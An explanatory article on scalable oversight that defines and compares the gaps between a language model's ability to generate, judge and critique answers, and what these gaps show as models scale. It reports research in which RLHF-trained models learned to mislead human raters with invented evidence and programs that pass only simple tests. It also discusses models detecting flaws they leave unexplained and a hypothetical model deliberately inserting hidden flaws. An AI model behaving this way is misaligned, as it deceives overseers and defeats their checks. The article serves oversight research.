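# Gaps between generating, judging and critiquing answers as AI models scale, and what they show about oversight

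## Why it matters whether a model can see and explain its mistakes

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions, write code and do other work. The same model can be a *generator*, which writes an answer, or a *verifier*, which judges whether an answer, its own or another model's, is good. It can also write a *critique*, which explains what is wrong with an answer so that someone else can check the explanation. A model that is good at one of these tasks may not be good at the others. Researchers have measured these differences since 2022, mainly because they hope to use models to check the work of models, which will work only if the models remain good enough at checking the answers they are given.

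### How human judgement trains a model

A standard way to turn a raw language model into a useful assistant is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's answers or say which of two is better, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgments. The language model then writes many new answers, the reward model scores each one, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. The reward model saves human labor. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, about 50,000 human comparisons supported some 300,000 rounds of training, according to Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022).

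The method requires people to recognize a good answer, which is usually quicker than writing one. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, regard this requirement as the method's fundamental limit. Once even seasoned experts cannot reliably tell whether an answer is correct, their ratings no longer reliably favor correct answers.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes whether an answer is correct, whether a human rater approves of it, and what score the reward model gives it. Training optimizes only the score. Suppose a generator makes two kinds of mistake equally often, and raters catch only one kind. Training removes the mistakes that raters catch, but the others remain because they aren't penalized, and they become more common if they make answers more persuasive. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than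 You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) likewise argues that when AI agents do research, the errors that survive such training are concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

Wen and colleagues looked for this effect in an ordinary training run. They used RLHF to train models with 7 billion parameters on questions about long passages and on programming problems, and paid people to judge the answers before and after training. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points across three set-ups, while correctness barely changed. The share of wrong reading answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% under one reward model and from 47% to 70% under another. For wrong programs, it rose by 18 points. The trained models had learned, for example, to cite invented evidence for wrong answers and to write programs that passed the evaluators' simple tests but failed harder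 ones.

The models were small, and the evaluators had only three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program. Even before the training, they misjudged two in five reading answers. So the experiment is good evidence that the mechanism exists, but poor evidence of how much it affects large commercial models with better-paid raters.

How soon this becomes a problem depends on the task. Bowkis and colleagues place tasks on a spectrum from *crisp* to *fuzzy*. A crisp task has a clear test of success, such as a set of tests for a program or a proof checker for a proof, so developers can train against the test instead of against human opinion. A fuzzy task, like working out what a set of experiments implies, has no such test, and experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge (anyone can say whether a photograph contains a bus). The problem arises on fuzzy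 tasks where human judgement is systematically wrong. Leike, by then at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the present was the easy case because people could still read and understand what models produced. Leike reported little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite much of a year's research.

### Giving the judge some help

*Scalable oversight* methods aim to let people evaluate the output of models more capable than themselves. The simplest, and the one that matters most here, is assisted oversight, in which a person judges the answer with help from an AI model, such as a written critique.

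McAleese and colleagues give an example from programming. A user asks for a function that opens a file but refuses any file outside a folder named "/safedir". ChatGPT's solution checks whether the file's full path starts with "/safedir", which looks sensible, and a tired reviewer might well approve it. A second model comments that the check is insecure because someone could give another folder a similar name. The reviewer can then confirm the bug in a minute by trying the path "/safedir-old/passwords.txt", which starts with the right characters but lies outside the folder. Without the comment, the reviewer would have had to think of that trick while considering everything else that might be wrong with the code. Paid reviewers in the same study spent a median of about fifty minutes writing a critique of a single example.

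This kind of help is already in use outside research. By December 2025 an automated reviewer at OpenAI was examining every pull request (a proposed change to shared code) inside the company, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. They name over-reliance as a serious risk, because a team may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee. *Confirmation Bias* (2026), a reanalysis of earlier experiments on assisted judgement, points to a related habit, in which people answer a question themselves when they know the answer and otherwise defer to the model. This can produce good scores while the model is mostly right. But it provides less and less oversight as the model becomes more capable than its judge, so the value of a critique depends on how far the person can check it and does.

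Assistance can also be built up in stages. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed doing this through *recursive reward modeling*. Developers first train an assistant on tasks that people can judge alone. The assistant then helps people judge a harder task, and their judgements train a more capable model, which helps them judge a still harder one. For example, training a model to write fantasy novels could require people to read and score thousands of them, which would be impractical. An assistant could help by summarizing the plot, checking the grammar and tracing how each character develops. Each of these tasks is simpler than writing the novel and easier to judge.

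Leike and colleagues leave open whether small errors at one level grow into larger errors at the next. Deciding how to divide up the judging is also difficult, because if nobody assesses some aspect of the novel, training may push that aspect in any direction. The person at the top must also know when to trust the assistant. Leike called this a core open part of the scheme in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023).

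### One summary, three abilities

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) includes a short example that illustrates generating, judging and critiquing an answer. The narrator of a story describes a quiet king who gives no orders and does every job himself, and in the last line thanks "king Steve. Minecraft Steve." The task is to summarize the story's setting. The summary describes a medieval kingdom with an active and good king but leaves out that the kingdom is inside a video game.

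The first ability is writing that summary. The second is sensing that something is wrong with it. "Sensing" here refers only to the probability that the model assigns to "yes" when it is given the story and the summary and asked whether the summary contains flaws. The third is naming the flaw, which in this case means saying that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game.

Judging and critiquing help a human overseer in very different ways. A bare "yes" leaves the person to trust the verdict or reread the whole story, while a named flaw lets them check the last line themselves. Verdicts are still useful, since a developer can take several answers and keep the one with the best verdict. But if a model's verdicts are better than its critiques, the model has information about its errors that it doesn't give the person in a form they can check. OpenAI raised this worry in *AI-written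 critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), asking whether models tell us everything they know.

A model may fail to explain a flaw it detects without concealing anything. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model judging summaries may have learned to recognize the writing style of an author whose summaries tend to be poor, and so correctly predict a flaw without knowing what it is. To study such cases, they put generating, judging and critiquing on one scale so that they could measure the gap between any two.

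### The premise that checking is easier

All of this assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues stated this assumption explicitly in 2018. If it holds, a person with an assistant has an advantage over a generator about as capable as the assistant.

The formal model for the assumption comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. A solved sudoku is quick to check, because one only has to confirm that each row, column and box holds the digits 1 to 9. Solving the puzzle may take an hour and several false starts. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can decide quickly, and NP is the class for which it can quickly check a proposed solution that proves a "yes". "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe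 that NP is larger than P, which would mean that some problems are quick to check but slow to solve.

Leike and colleagues extend the analogy, which they credit to 2018 work by Irving and colleagues. Ordinary human feedback resembles the formula ∃x φ(x), where the model has to find an answer x that passes the person's check φ. With an assistant, the formula becomes ∃x ∀y φ(x, y). This can be read as requiring an answer x that stands up to every objection y, where the person only has to judge one objection at a time. More levels of assistance add more alternations of "there is" and "for all", which makes it possible to handle harder problems.

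John Wentworth objects in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that the argument from NP is circular. NP consists by definition of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the most one can conclude is that checking is easier than solving where checking is easy. Checking can also be harder. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no general procedure can decide for every program whether it stops. This seems right as a point of logic, and Leike already granted similar exceptions in his 2022 essay, such as that signing one's name is easier than telling whether a scribble is a genuine signature. The remaining claim, that checking is easier for the tasks people care about, needs evidence from experience.

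Leike offers some evidence that judging work is easier than producing it. A paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS takes perhaps a thousand hours to write and about twelve to review, yet in an experiment, two separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. This is informative but weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees can share a blind spot, and they will agree fairly often simply because the conference rejects most submissions.

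The premise seems to fail for advice on economic policy. Suppose a model recommends a tax reform, and a second model objects that the reform will raise unemployment within five years. The objection is itself a forecast, about as hard to check as the recommendation, and it contains nothing that can be tried out the way the code reviewer could try the file path. Asking for help with the objection leads to more forecasts. Saunders and colleagues describe how this can become circular, as when a question about climate change raises economic questions whose answers depend on the effects of climate change. When asked about the higher levels of the scheme in a 2023 interview, Leike doubted that people had a good system even then for telling good economic policy from bad.

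Leike cautions that an answer constructed to get past the checker may be much harder to check than a typical one, which matters for any model trained to please a judge. Checking may also be harder when the checker cannot safely run a program to see what it does. Rewriting the program could then take less work than finding a hidden flaw in it.

### What it means for a model to scale

The premise is about tasks, so it leaves open whether a particular model checks answers better than it writes them, and how any difference changes as models "scale". That word can mean several things.

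Scale can mean the number of *parameters*, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. It can also mean *training compute*, the total amount of calculation used in training, which depends on both the size of the model and the amount of text. McAleese and colleagues plot their models as fractions of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4. Saunders and colleagues instead used *loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower loss counts as a larger scale. Their five models had different training data, so comparing parameter counts would have been misleading. Scale can also mean *time spent reasoning*, usually measured by the number of tokens, or word fragments, that a model writes before giving its answer. Trębacz and colleagues varied how many tokens a code reviewer could use and counted how many known bugs it still found.

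Parameters, compute and loss describe a trained model, while reasoning time describes how someone uses it. This matters for oversight because when one model both writes and checks answers, making it larger changes both the answers and the checker, but extra reasoning time can go to the checker alone. A trend seen when increasing one of these therefore settles little about the effect of increasing the others.

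When the writer and checker improve together, the checker should judge better, but the writer should also make fewer crude mistakes, leaving errors that are harder to find. OpenAI's code generator and code reviewer are the same underlying model, and Trębacz and colleagues expect the two to improve in parallel. They say they have to keep watching whether the reviewer keeps an advantage, with no clean way to measure it directly. For code and everything else that models write, the question is whether their judgements and critiques will improve fast enough to catch their own increasingly subtle errors.

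## How the gaps between answering, judging and critiquing are defined

Saunders and colleagues measure how well a model writes, judges and critiques in a common unit, the quality of the final answer. They ask how good a model's answers are on their own, and how much better they become when the model's verdicts or critiques decide which answer to keep. Subtracting the share of good answers from the share of correct verdicts would not work, because random guessing gets half of all yes-or-no verdicts right but cannot produce a good summary.

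### Three abilities on one scale

The method is *best-of-N* selection, which means sampling N answers to the same question, ranking them and keeping the top one. It gives three scores:

- **G** is the average quality of the generator's answers with no selection.
- **D** is the average quality of the answer kept when the model's own verdicts do the ranking.
- **C** is the average quality of the answer kept when the model's critiques do the ranking, after a human or an answer key has checked them.

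Saunders and colleagues mostly used N = 2. On the summary task, the model writes two summaries. For D, it estimates the probability that each summary has flaws, and the summary with the lower probability is kept. For C, it writes a critique of each summary, even if it must invent a flaw. A person decides whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is, and the summary with the less damaging critique is kept. People then judge the quality of the kept summaries. On artificial tasks, such as adding two six-digit numbers, the researchers use an answer key for checking. Each model learned to write, judge and critique in the same training run, so a gap should not arise merely because the critic and the writer are different models.

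Saunders and colleagues give two reasons for preferring this ranking method to the plain accuracy of verdicts. The first is calibration. Accuracy requires a cut-off that turns a probability into a "yes" or a "no", while ranking does not. The best cut-off depends on how often the answers are flawed. Their verifiers all learned from the same data, but the small models' summaries had flaws more often than the large models', so no single cut-off would suit every model.

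Accuracy also combines two skills, recognizing which questions are hard and telling better answers to the same question from worse ones. A verifier might detect only that some passages are hard to summarize and predict flaws in every summary of them. Its accuracy could be quite high, but it would be useless for choosing between two summaries of the same passage, which is what best-of-N requires.

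The method also previews training while using little compute. If selecting answers by verdict or critique yields better ones, a model should be able to learn something from the same signal. With N = 2, however, the method tests a verifier far less than training against it would, because the verifier only has to choose between two ordinary answers.

### The three gaps

The gaps are differences between these scores:

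GD gap = D − G

GC gap = C − G

CD gap = D − C

The GD gap is therefore the sum of the GC gap and the CD gap. Suppose 50% of a model's single answers are right, compared with 56% when answers are selected by critiques and 60% when they are selected by verdicts. The GD gap is then 10 points. Selecting by critiques, which a person can check, adds 6 of those points (the GC gap). Getting the other 4 (the CD gap) requires taking the model's verdicts on trust.

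The GD and GC gaps should not be negative, since that would mean selection does worse than picking at random. The sign of the CD gap is less certain. Saunders and colleagues expected it to be positive, because a model may detect a flaw that it cannot explain. But their definition gives C an advantage, because a human checks the critiques but not the verdicts. A model can try out a critique it has little confidence in, and the checker will discard it if it is wrong. Writing a critique may also improve a model's reasoning, as writing out the steps does in arithmetic. Either effect can make the CD gap negative.

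Saunders and colleagues regard the human check as a benefit of involving a person, but they also define variants of C that change the person's role. One replaces the person with the model's own estimate of how helpful each critique is. Others show the person eight critiques of each answer, or only the most promising of eight. The CD gap therefore depends on how many critiques the model may write and whether a person or the model checks them.

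D depends on the method too. McAleese and colleagues, who call the CD gap the "DC gap", trained verifiers to tell whether someone had inserted a bug into a program. In the tenth of cases where their largest verifier was most confidently wrong, critique models still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. They tentatively concluded that training a verifier was not enough to extract a model's knowledge. A small CD gap might therefore mean either that the critiques are thorough or that the verdicts also miss many flaws.

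### A ceiling on the win rate

One way to score the selected answer is by its *win rate*, the share of head-to-head comparisons it wins against an ordinary answer from the same generator, with ties counting as half. G is then 50% by definition. Saunders and colleagues note that D and C can be at most 1 − 1/(2N), or 75% for N = 2.

This formula applies when the opponent is drawn at random from the N sampled answers. The opponent is the selected answer itself with probability 1/N, which counts as a tie, or half a win, and a perfect selector wins all the other comparisons. Its win rate is therefore (1 − 1/N) + 1/(2N), or 1 − 1/(2N). The limit is lower against a freshly sampled opponent. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is N/(N + 1), or about 67% for N = 2. Two studies could therefore report different win rates for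 equally good selectors only because they chose the opponent differently.

When answers are simply right or wrong, the win rate equals (1 + accuracy after selection − accuracy before) / 2, so a 10-point gain in accuracy gives a win rate of 55%. Ties are common on such tasks, so even a perfect choice between two answers cannot push the win rate above 62.5%. A win rate of 60% is close to that limit, but it is well below the limit for summaries that people can nearly always rank.

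### The generation-verification gap

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define the *generation-verification gap*, which is closely related to the GD gap. They wanted to know when a model can improve by training on its own answers after filtering out the ones it judges bad. Their definition also covers cases where the generator f and the verifier g are different models.

Let J(f) be the average quality of f's answers over all questions. The verifier scores each answer, and the scores determine how much weight each answer gets. In the simplest version, answers that reach a threshold stay and the rest go. If f_g stands for the generator after this filtering, then

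generation-verification gap = J(f_g) − J(f).

In their experiments, Song and colleagues drew 128 answers to each question, had the verifier score each one, and filtered the answers by score. The gap is the accuracy of the remaining answers minus the accuracy of all 128. On a single question, it is positive when the scores tend to give better answers more weight. A verifier that approves everything has a gap of zero, even if 90% of the answers are right and its verdicts are therefore 90% accurate.

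Song and colleagues point out a weakness of this measure. If a generator is already right 99% of the time, the gap cannot exceed one point, and the few remaining errors are probably subtle. So they also define a *relative gap*, which divides the gain on each question by the room for improvement on that question:

relative gap = the average over questions x of [J_x(f_g) − J_x(f)] / [U_max − J_x(f)].

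Here J_x is the average quality on question x, and U_max is the highest possible quality, which is 1 for right-or-wrong answers.

The relative gap divides each question's gain by the generator's error rate on that question before averaging, so questions that the generator nearly always gets right can dominate the result. Suppose filtering raises accuracy from 50% to 60% on one question and lowers it from 98% to 97% on another. The average gain is 4.5 percentage points, but the relative gains are +20% and −50%, so the relative gap is −15%. Song and colleagues report a similar result for Qwen-1.5 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With one method of scoring answers, the gap is +0.70 percentage points and the relative gap is −0.35%.

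The relative gaps in their tables may not all follow the same formula. For the same model, one set of multiple-choice verdicts gains 7.18 points out of a possible 46.83, or 15.3%. This matches the reported relative gap almost exactly, as if the division had come after the averaging. With yes-or-no verdicts that follow written reasoning, the same calculation gives 8.7%, against a reported 14.06%. Comparing relative gaps across verification methods is therefore risky.

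Two later papers use similar measures for yes-or-no verdicts. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, sample 64 answers per question and define "verification gain" as the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, define "verifier gain" as the verifier's precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) minus the generator's accuracy. They intend it as the limit on the gain from resampling until the verifier accepts an answer. But a verifier can also raise its precision over a whole set of questions by accepting answers to easy questions and rejecting answers to hard ones, the skill that Saunders and colleagues wanted to exclude.

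Zhou and colleagues also report two rates that describe the verifier more directly. The *acceptance rate*, or true positive rate (TPR), is the share of correct answers that it accepts. The *error-detection rate*, or true negative rate (TNR), is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the two, so a verifier that accepts every answer scores 50%.

### The same phrase with other meanings

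Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, use "generation-verification gap" for almost the opposite quantity. Their system, Weaver, combines many imperfect verifiers to pick one of K answers. Their gap is *Pass@K*, the share of questions for which at least one of the K answers is right, minus the share for which Weaver picks a right answer. It measures how often Weaver misses a right answer that was available.

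Suppose a generator's first answer is right on 60% of questions, and at least one of its 100 answers is right on 90%. A verifier that picks a right answer on 75% of questions has a gap of 15 points by either definition. A better verifier that succeeds on 85% has a gap of 25 points in Song and colleagues' sense, because it gains more over the first answer, but only 5 points in Saad-Falcon and colleagues' sense. With the generator and K fixed, the two gaps add up to Pass@K minus first-answer accuracy, here 30 points. A shrinking gap in Saad-Falcon and colleagues' sense is therefore an improvement for Weaver, but in Song and colleagues' sense it may mean that the verifier is getting worse relative to the generator.

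Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, warn that researchers apply the phrase to several distinct phenomena. For a model that checks its own answers, they use another formula, the accuracy of its verdicts minus the accuracy of its answers. By this formula, a model that answers correctly 10% of the time and always judges its answers wrong has a gap of 80 points, although its verdicts are useless for choosing an answer. When they score verdicts on answers that users propose, they avoid this problem by subtracting the score a model would get by always giving the more likely verdict.

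*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) uses "generation-verification gap" for a property of problems, namely that a good verifier is simpler to learn than a good generator. Some measures with similar names do not involve correctness. The "generator-validator gap" in *RankAlign* (2025) concerns whether the answers a model is likely to write are also the ones it is likely to endorse. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) compares a model's uncertainty about single answers with its uncertainty about its best-of-N picks, so a confidently wrong model would look capable. From here on, "generation-verification gap" has Song and colleagues' meaning unless otherwise noted.

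### How a gap can change while checking skill stays the same

Even with a fixed definition, the gap can change when the verifier does not. The following example is an original calculation, not taken from any of these papers.

If a generator answers a question correctly with probability p, two independent answers are both right with probability p² and both wrong with probability (1 − p)². In these cases the verifier's choice makes no difference. With probability 2p(1 − p), exactly one answer is right, and the verifier picks it with probability a. Song and colleagues tested a tournament method whose first round works this way. A verifier compares answers in pairs, and the winners advance.

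Accuracy after selection is p² + 2p(1 − p)a. Subtracting p leaves a gain of p(1 − p)(2a − 1), and dividing by the room for improvement, 1 − p, gives a relative gain of p(2a − 1). The table fixes the verifier's skill at a = 0.8 and varies only the generator. The last column gives the gap as Saad-Falcon and colleagues define it.

| Generator's accuracy (p) | Gain | Relative gain | Shortfall from the best available answer |
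|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.054 | 0.06 | 0.036 |
| 0.3 | 0.126 | 0.18 | 0.084 |
| 0.5 | 0.150 | 0.30 | 0.100 |
| 0.7 | 0.126 | 0.42 | 0.084 |
| 0.9 | 0.054 | 0.54 | 0.036 |

The verifier's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stays the same as p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, but all three measures change. The gain falls from 0.15 to 0.054, which makes the verifier seem to be falling behind, while the relative gain rises from 0.30 to 0.54, which makes it seem to be pulling ahead. The shortfall shrinks, which would count as progress in Weaver.

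The relative gain can rise even when the verifier's skill falls. At p = 0.9, that skill could fall from 0.8 to 0.67 before the relative gain dropped back to 0.30. Song and colleagues found that the relative gap rises with training compute under some verification methods, but the generators also became more accurate, so the finding is weaker evidence of better checking than it seems.

Filtering has the same problem. If a verifier accepts 80% of right answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones, filtering raises accuracy by 0.30 at p = 0.5 but by only about 0.07 at p = 0.9. The relative gain, which is the gain divided by 1 − p, rises from 0.60 to about 0.73.

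In the two-answer case, dividing the gain by the gain from a perfect verifier, p(1 − p), gives 2a − 1, which doesn't depend on p and is 0.6 in every row of the table. On a real benchmark p varies from question to question, so the calculation would have to count only the pairs with one right and one wrong answer. Even then, a could fall without the verifier getting worse, if a stronger generator's wrong answers were harder to tell from its right ones.

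## Which trends would show oversight keeping pace, and which would show it stalling

The GD gap is the gain from a model's verdicts, the GC gap is the gain from its critiques, and the CD gap is the GD gap minus the GC gap. A gap that shrinks from one generation of models to the next may be good or bad news for oversight, because a difference between two scores can shrink when the lower one rises or when the higher one falls. All three gaps also depend on how often the generator is right. The table gives two readings of each trend.

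| Trend | Favorable reading | Less favorable reading |
|---|---|---|
| GD gap rises | Verdicts improve faster than answers | The generator goes from rarely right to right half the time, so even an unchanged verifier gains more |
| GD gap stays flat | The verifier improves enough to keep finding the errors that remain | The verifier gets worse, but more often has a right and a wrong answer to choose between |
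| GD gap falls | Training has taught the model to write the answers that its verdicts would have picked | The verifier misses the subtler errors that remain |
| GC gap rises | Critiques name more of the real flaws | Critiques become more persuasive, and the people they persuade also score the answers |
| GC gap stays flat | Critiques keep up with subtler flaws | Critiques get worse, but the people checking them get better |
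| GC gap falls | Answers have fewer flaws to name | The remaining flaws are harder to name or to confirm |
| CD gap rises | Verdicts improve and critiques get no worse | The model explains less of what it detects |
| CD gap stays flat | Verdicts and critiques both improve | The model keeps detecting flaws that it does not explain |
| CD gap falls | Critiques catch up with verdicts | Verdicts get worse |

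The GD gap can stay flat while the verifier gets much better or worse at picking the right answer. In the two-answer calculation above, the gap is p(1 − p)(2a − 1), where p is the generator's accuracy and a is the chance that the verifier picks the right answer when only one of the two is right. If the gap stays at 10 points while p rises from 50% to 80%, a has risen from 70% to about 81%. If it stays at 10 points while p rises from 20% to 50%, a has fallen from about 81% to 70%.

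### When training moves judgement into the answers

Saunders and colleagues point out that a model selecting among its own answers is itself a better generator, so a GD gap partly reflects how much computation goes into each answer. Training can make this improvement permanent, which Huang and Block (2024) call "sharpening" in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. The model checks its own answers during training and learns to give immediately the ones it would otherwise have found by sampling and checking. It gains no new information, but it no longer needs to search. If sharpening works perfectly, the GD gap disappears because selecting among the model's answers no longer improves on its first one.

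Song and colleagues repeatedly trained each of four Qwen-1.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on the answers to school mathematics problems that it had generated and judged correct. Accuracy rose, and the generation-verification gap fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every model size.

After training, the 7-billion-parameter model was more likely to produce at least one right answer in a few attempts but less likely to in many, which sharpening alone does not explain. Song and colleagues suggest that the model converged on wrong answers to some questions because it could not recognize rare correct ones. When all its answers to a question are wrong, even a perfect verifier cannot improve the result by choosing among them. A gap near zero can therefore include questions on which the model's own judgements trained it to answer correctly as well as questions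 on which they trained it to answer wrongly.

A developer can check whether training has worsened a model's judgement by having the old and new models judge the same set of answers, saved from before the training. If the new model's verdicts are as good as the old one's, a smaller gap does not come from a general loss of judgement. Finding out whether the new model can catch its own new errors takes a separate test, with an answer key or a stronger checker.

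A clearly negative GD gap is easier to interpret. Saunders and colleagues suggest that choosing answers by the verifier's verdicts could become worse than choosing at random if training over-optimizes the generator against the verifier. The answers the verifier rates highest are then often the ones it rates highly by mistake.

### Flaws that a model detects but does not explain

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike describes the CD gap as probably the closest available measure of how well people can elicit a model's knowledge. By this reading, a steady positive gap across model sizes means that larger models still detect flaws they do not explain. Leike found the gap measured in 2022 surprisingly small, but worried that it did not shrink with model size.

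Such a gap may have ordinary causes. In an appendix, Saunders and colleagues note that people can tell cats from dogs at a glance but would struggle to explain why a particular photograph of a cat does not show a dog. A model's judgments may likewise rest on statistical cues that are often reliable but hard to justify. Saunders and colleagues are unsure whether the gap would close completely even for something as explicit as a mathematical proof.

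Oversight can also improve while the CD gap stays constant. Verdicts might add 10 points to answer quality and critiques 6 for one model, then 20 and 16 for a later model. The gap is 4 points both times, but critiques now add 80% as much as verdicts, up from 60%. The gap can also shrink without any progress in oversight, because the generator is right more often. If verdicts pick the right answer from a pair with one right and one wrong answer 80% of the time, and critiques do so 70% of the time, the CD gap is 5 points for a generator that is right half the time but only 1.8 points for one that is right 90% of the time.

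The human check on critiques can make the CD gap negative, but Saunders and colleagues expect this check to matter less as models grow. Confirming a critique is much easier than finding one, so a very large model should learn to predict which critiques a person will accept. Critiques rated by the model itself should then be about as useful for selecting answers as critiques rated by a person. The gap could still remain negative, because writing a critique takes more computation than answering "yes" or "no". A fairer comparison than theirs would give the verifier as much time to reason as the critic.

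A negative CD gap would be good news where reliable labels are unavailable. If nobody has discovered a common security vulnerability, people labeling programs as safe or unsafe will mark the vulnerable ones as safe, and a verifier trained on those labels will learn to approve them. A critique model trained to predict whether a person could confirm a criticism might still point out the vulnerability, since a person who is shown it can check it. Saunders and colleagues use this example to argue that, without reliable labels, developers may be able to train better critics than verifiers. Some vulnerabilities may be impossible for a model to explain to anyone, and neither method would help with those.

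The GC gap does not directly compare how well a model writes with how well it critiques, so it is easy to misread. Informally, either ability could be ahead. Saunders and colleagues observe that a person may know how to smile for a photograph but not how to explain why someone else's smile looks false, while finding fault with a weak plot is easier than writing a good story. But the measured gap falls below zero only if critiques select answers worse than chance, so a model that writes very well and produces useless critiques has a GC gap of about zero.

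Such a model would be hard to train on tasks that people need critiques to judge. When it wrote a poor answer that looked good, its critiques would not expose the problem, and the reward would still favor the answer. Saunders and colleagues therefore recommend improving the critic until the GC gap is positive, in a discussion they call highly speculative. They regard closing the CD gap as more ambitious. A model that could explain to people what is wrong with each of its poor answers would let them notice misleading answers directly.

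### Flaws that appear in no gap

A CD gap of zero shows only that a model's verdicts and critiques select answers equally well, not that either does so well. Both might pick the right answer over a wrong one 90% of the time, or both might do no better than chance. Suppose a model writes an encryption program whose "random" keys an attacker could predict. If the model then judges the program correct, and its critique criticizes only a variable name, it has missed the flaw both times, and the flaw adds nothing to the CD gap.

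If the people scoring the answers also miss the flaw, both the selected and unselected answers look better than they are. Saunders and colleagues call this a large caveat to their results on summaries, where human judgement was the only standard. They consider it especially serious if people systematically miss certain kinds of flaw, because collecting more judgements would not average out the errors.

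*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studies a similar blind spot in pairs of models that judge the same claims. It measures "false agreement", in which both models accept a false claim. How often this happens depends on how many errors each model makes and how much those errors overlap. If one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%, both will accept 0.5% of them when their errors are independent. If the second model makes only errors that the first also makes, both will accept 5%, which is ten times as many, even though neither model's accuracy has changed.

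In a test of 15 models on five sets of claims, up to 37% of the claims that both models in a pair accepted were false. Pairing models from different families made their errors less correlated but hardly changed the rate of false agreement, because the models' individual error rates mattered more.

One method can detect some shared errors without an answer key. Each model judges two opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, the method misses the error because their answers are consistent.

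Verdicts and critiques from a single model probably share at least as many errors as verdicts from two different models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after allowing for their higher accuracy. As models scale, agreement between checkers may therefore become weaker evidence that an answer is right.

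### Cleaner output from a weaker check

So a verifier can be failing even when the gap is small, or when the quality of the answers it accepts is rising. In an example with assumed numbers, a generator improves from 70% to 90% correct, but its remaining errors become harder to spot. The verifier accepts 90% of correct answers throughout, while the share of errors it detects falls from 70% to 20%.

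| Out of 1,000 answers | Earlier generator | Later generator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 630 of 700 | 810 of 900 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 90 of 300 | 80 of 100 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 12.5% | 9.0% |
| Share of rejected answers that are wrong | 75% | 18% |
| Balanced accuracy | 80% | 55% |
| Generation-verification gap | 17.5 points | 1.0 point |

The accepted answers contain fewer errors than before only because the generator improved. The verifier now misses four out of five errors. If it still caught 70% of them, only 3.6% of accepted answers would be wrong. These numbers are invented, but Zhou and colleagues measured error detection falling as generators became stronger.

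Something similar happens with medical tests. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains that as a disease becomes rarer, a patient with a negative result is more likely to be healthy, even if the test stays the same. In the example, errors become rarer fast enough to outweigh the test getting much worse.

Which figure matters depends on how people use the verdicts. Someone about to use one accepted answer should care about the 9.0% chance that it is wrong. A company that publishes every accepted answer also has to consider volume. If people ask the better generator twice as many questions, the number of published errors rises from 90 to 160. For an expert who rechecks rejected answers, what matters is that only 18% of them are now wrong, so most of the work is now clearing false alarms.

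The error-detection rate matters most when the verifier has to stop a particular dangerous error, or when errors may be deliberate. The 9.0% figure holds only while the generator is right 90% of the time. If a model began putting flaws into half of its answers, and these were as hard to spot as its ordinary errors, 47% of the answers that passed the weaker check would be flawed. With the earlier error-detection rate of 70%, 25% would be.

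Calling the verifier repeatedly on the same answer may not help. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives a constructed example in which a generator is right 40% of the time and 60% of its wrong answers fool the verifier on three calls out of four. With one call per answer, 56.1% of accepted answers are correct. With a majority vote over very many calls, this falls to 50%, because wrong answers that fool the verifier on most calls are then almost always accepted.

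When verdicts serve as the reward in training, the important quantity is J, the acceptance rate for correct answers minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyze a common form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In their mathematical model, the share of wrong answers shrinks to zero if J is positive and grows until they dominate if J is negative. As long as J is positive, noise in the verifier slows learning but does not change the end result. They found the same boundary at J = 0 when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with deliberately corrupted rewards.

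In the example, J falls from 0.6 to 0.1. By Rad and colleagues' formula, the average reward for a correct answer drops from 1.34 standard deviations above the average for a wrong one to 0.32 above. Training would still push in the right direction, but more weakly, and a small further drop in J would reverse it.

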